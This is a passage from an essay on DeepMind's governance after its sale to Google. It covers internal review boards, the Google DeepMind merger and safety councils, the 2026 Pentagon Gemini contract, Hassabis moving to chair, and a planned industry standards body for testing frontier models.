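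DeepMind could also have tried to fund itself from revenue. Suleyman's health division planned to charge hospitals for Streams, a program meant to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse, with the fee based on results. By the end of 2017 he had signed agreements with four large NHS hospitals. That was a small customer base for a lab spending hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and Google took over the division in late 2018.

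The more ambitious idea was a secret team that would use AI to trade financial markets. In December 2015 a group from BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, came to London to discuss a joint project, which the two sides later called "DeepTick". DeepMind decided to work on it alone and assigned it more than twenty researchers and engineers. According to a former employee, the system sometimes beat the market in simulations, but financial data proved difficult even for AI. Hassabis had other priorities, and the project ended without publicity.

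Even a successful trading system would have needed a large fund. At a yearly profit of 10 percent, the team would have had to manage about $7.5 billion to cover DeepMind's 2018 costs. BlackRock could have supplied that much, but once DeepMind chose to continue without BlackRock, Alphabet was the obvious source of capital.

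## What oversight did DeepMind get instead, and has it held?

DeepMind got a review board inside Google instead of independence. Hassabis announced it in April 2021, on the video call where he told employees that the talks had failed. Google also planned to expand its own AI ethics research team, according to Singh. Neither company appears to have published the board's membership, powers or any of its decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether it ever stopped anything.

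Google's executives had the majority on this board, whereas under the founders' plan independent directors would have had the deciding votes. Such a board can still be useful, because senior executives can make a careless team justify its work and halt a product faster than outsiders could. But it can't restrain Google's own leadership, which is what the founders wanted a board to do.

### The merger and the safety councils

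In April 2023, while Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI's ChatGPT, it merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab, Google DeepMind. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told employees they needed to work faster and "simplify the way we make decisions". He promised to build AI safely and responsibly, but the only new body he announced was a Scientific Board to oversee the direction of research. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been at DeepMind since its early days, would lead the board. Hassabis, Legg, Kavukcuoglu and two senior Google researchers, Jeff Dean and Zoubin Ghahramani, would choose its members.

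The merger made a separation far less likely. In 2017 DeepMind was a research lab whose loss Google could have absorbed. The merged lab builds Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and much of its search engine, so Google could no longer let the lab go without giving up one of its main products.

In March 2026, Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* listed two internal councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI Principles, its published rules for AI work. Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president for responsibility, co-chaired the council. Legg led the AGI Safety Council, which analyses the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

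The lab also has a Frontier Safety Framework, a set of procedures for testing whether a model has reached a capability level that could cause severe harm. The procedures include an explicit decision on whether a model's risks are acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 the lab added lower capability levels to catch less extreme risks earlier. The framework is much more precise than the ban on "bad purposes" that DeepMind's staff struggled to define in 2017.

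But all three named leaders of these councils are employees. Google DeepMind doesn't say whom the councils answer to or whether they can block a release. They presumably answer to the lab's leadership, and through it to Pichai. Google also writes the principles that the Responsibility and Safety Council applies, and can change them.

In late August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people from the lab into global affairs, closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some employees feared that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models. If this was King's team, as her title suggests, one chair of the lab's main review council may now work in global affairs.

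### Why the founders gave up on boards

When the founders spoke to Mallaby in 2024 and 2025, they described the negotiations as futile. They had come to think that a board would probably fail in a crisis, however well lawyers designed it. They thought trust between the people in charge, and a say in their decisions, would protect the public better.

Hassabis had an obvious reason to think so, since he had lost the argument over structure and stayed at Google. But he could also point out that two years after the talks ended, Google gave him control of Google Brain, its other main AI lab. An independent DeepMind would have had no say over Google Brain, which could have built AGI under whatever rules Google liked.

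Mallaby's book supports the founders' view with three cases. In 2016 DeepMind set up an Independent Review Panel to scrutinise its work with British hospitals. The members were unpaid outsiders who published their findings, and in June 2018 they pressed DeepMind to be clearer about its business model and its links to Alphabet. Five months later, Google announced that it was absorbing the health unit, and the panel closed.

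Google's own attempt was much shorter-lived. In March 2019 it announced an eight-person external advisory council to consider the ethics of its AI work. More than two thousand employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google cancelled the council nine days after announcing it.

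In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

The health panel is a weak example. Companies appoint independent reviewers to find faults, so public criticism from them may mean that they are doing their job. This panel's question about DeepMind's links to Alphabet turned out to be the right one, but the panel failed because it couldn't make anyone act on the answer.

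The advisory council also says little about the plan that the founders had spent years negotiating. Google created the council, chose its members and could cancel it with a blog post. DeepMind could likewise close the health panel once it became inconvenient or redundant. The founders had wanted a board with legal powers, in a company that Google didn't control, so that Google couldn't shut it down. The two cases are therefore better evidence for their original plan than for their later verdict.

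The failure of OpenAI's board is a more serious problem for the plan, because that board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive. It used that power, but lost to employees who could take their skills elsewhere and an investor ready to hire them. DeepMind's trustees could have lost in the same way if they had tried to overrule Hassabis, whose researchers were more loyal to him than to Google.

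But the founders mainly wanted protection from Google. In a dispute over a weapons contract, for example, many of the researchers would probably have sided with an independent board, and their threat to leave would have strengthened the board's position, though Google would still have had the money and the computers. The OpenAI case suggests that a board needs the staff's support as well as legal authority, which is a better reason to design boards carefully and explain their decisions well than to do without them.

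The founders' alternative also has to work in a crisis. It relies on trust, which depends on particular people staying in their jobs and continuing to agree with each other. Events at Google since 2025 have tested both.

### Google's military work

In 2018, after the protests over Project Maven, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the pledge from its AI Principles in February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, defended the new principles in a blog post. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security.

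*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. The contract is hard to reconcile with the ban on military use that DeepMind's founders attached to the 2014 sale. Neither Google nor Hassabis appears to have explained publicly what became of that ban. Google might argue that it covered only what the original company had invented, or that it had lapsed.

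More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at the lab, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". Turner, who had drafted stricter terms, resigned over it. In May, a group of London employees began the first formal campaign for a union at a leading AI lab. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service.

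The letter-writers appealed to Pichai, not Hassabis, which suggests they thought the decision was Pichai's. Hassabis may not have fought the contract, though, since his 2025 blog post suggests that he had changed his mind about at least some military work. This is also a problem for the founders' verdict, because a promise in a contract can survive a change of mind by the person who asked for it, while personal influence can't.

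An independent DeepMind might have refused, but an unusual legal structure would not have guaranteed it. OpenAI signed a similar deal despite having a nonprofit parent, as did several other companies, including Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic, a lab outside the technology giants, refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products.

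### Hassabis gives up the chief executive's job

On August 5, 2026, Pichai announced that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, while still running Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took over the lab, including Gemini and the longer-term research, as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, and no one succeeded Hassabis as chief executive.

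*The next chapter of our AI momentum* contains messages to staff from Pichai and Hassabis, in which both men present the change as a way to free Hassabis for larger questions. Hassabis wrote that AGI was close and that he had decided to hand over daily operations to have "time and space to focus on the big picture". Pichai wrote that the two had long discussed a role in which Hassabis could devote himself to shaping the future of AGI. Pichai also wanted the lab to move faster, and Kavukcuoglu told employees that they had to work with "absolute intention and velocity", Axios reported.

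The lab was under pressure at the time. According to Nolan, Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, and several leading researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic. *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, reports that Brin urged hundreds of employees to speed up at a meeting in April. Engineers told Nolan that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time and that the lab was losing some of its independence. One called the change a "small step" in a continuing trend.

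Google disputes this. A spokesperson told Nolan that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu, and that Hassabis and many of its other leaders would stay in London. But The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that Google is concentrating its AI leadership at its Mountain View headquarters, where Kavukcuoglu now works.

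Hassabis may well have wanted the new job, and Google may also have wanted somebody else to run Gemini. But he now advises people he used to manage. As chief executive he could have delayed a release himself, unless Pichai overruled him, whereas as chair he would have to persuade Kavukcuoglu or Pichai to do it. He still has influence, and may be better placed to discuss AGI with Alphabet's leaders, but someone else now has authority over the lab's daily decisions.

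The main weakness of relying on trust and access is that Pichai can widen or narrow Hassabis's role without asking anyone outside Alphabet, as he could with any senior employee. It would have been harder for him to do that to an independent director, unless Alphabet controlled the appointment.

Dean left Google on the same day to start a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, with Google as a founding investor. He told The New York Times that the new company might make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interests. Google was therefore willing to fund scientists with an independent mission, as long as the lab itself stayed with Google.

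### A standards body for the whole industry

Three weeks before he stepped aside, Hassabis had proposed a new form of outside oversight in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called on the United States to set up a standards body for the most capable AI models, funded mostly by industry. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the American market. The body would test for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for signs of deception. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs.

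Demis Hassabis modelled his proposed watchdog on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said he wanted a majority of the board to be independent and hoped the body would be running by the end of the year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

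Hassabis now wanted independent members to hold more than half the seats, up from a third on the 3-3-3 board. He also wanted the proposed board to help coordinate a slowdown, a decision it would almost certainly have to make in a crisis. This seems odd at first, because he had told Mallaby that a board would probably fail in a crisis.

The two positions are compatible if the difference is legal force. A company's owners or staff can defeat its internal board, and a lab that slows down alone may lose to its rivals. A body with government backing could make every leading lab wait, and no lab could avoid the wait by moving its researchers to a competitor. On this reading, Hassabis still believed in governance but had given up on governing DeepMind separately from the rest of the industry. He was also returning to his earlier plan to stop near AGI and let outside scientists examine the models,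 except that the decision would no longer be his.

His plan depended on government supervision. In mid-September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a body based on his idea, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). But later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

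Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies had wanted federal supervision, but a draft White House order didn't win enough support within the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report. The White House then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

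The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself, and the companies had not said how it would enforce its rules. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the industry because American law requires most of them to belong to it. Without a similar law, Google could leave the authority or withdraw its money if it disliked a ruling.
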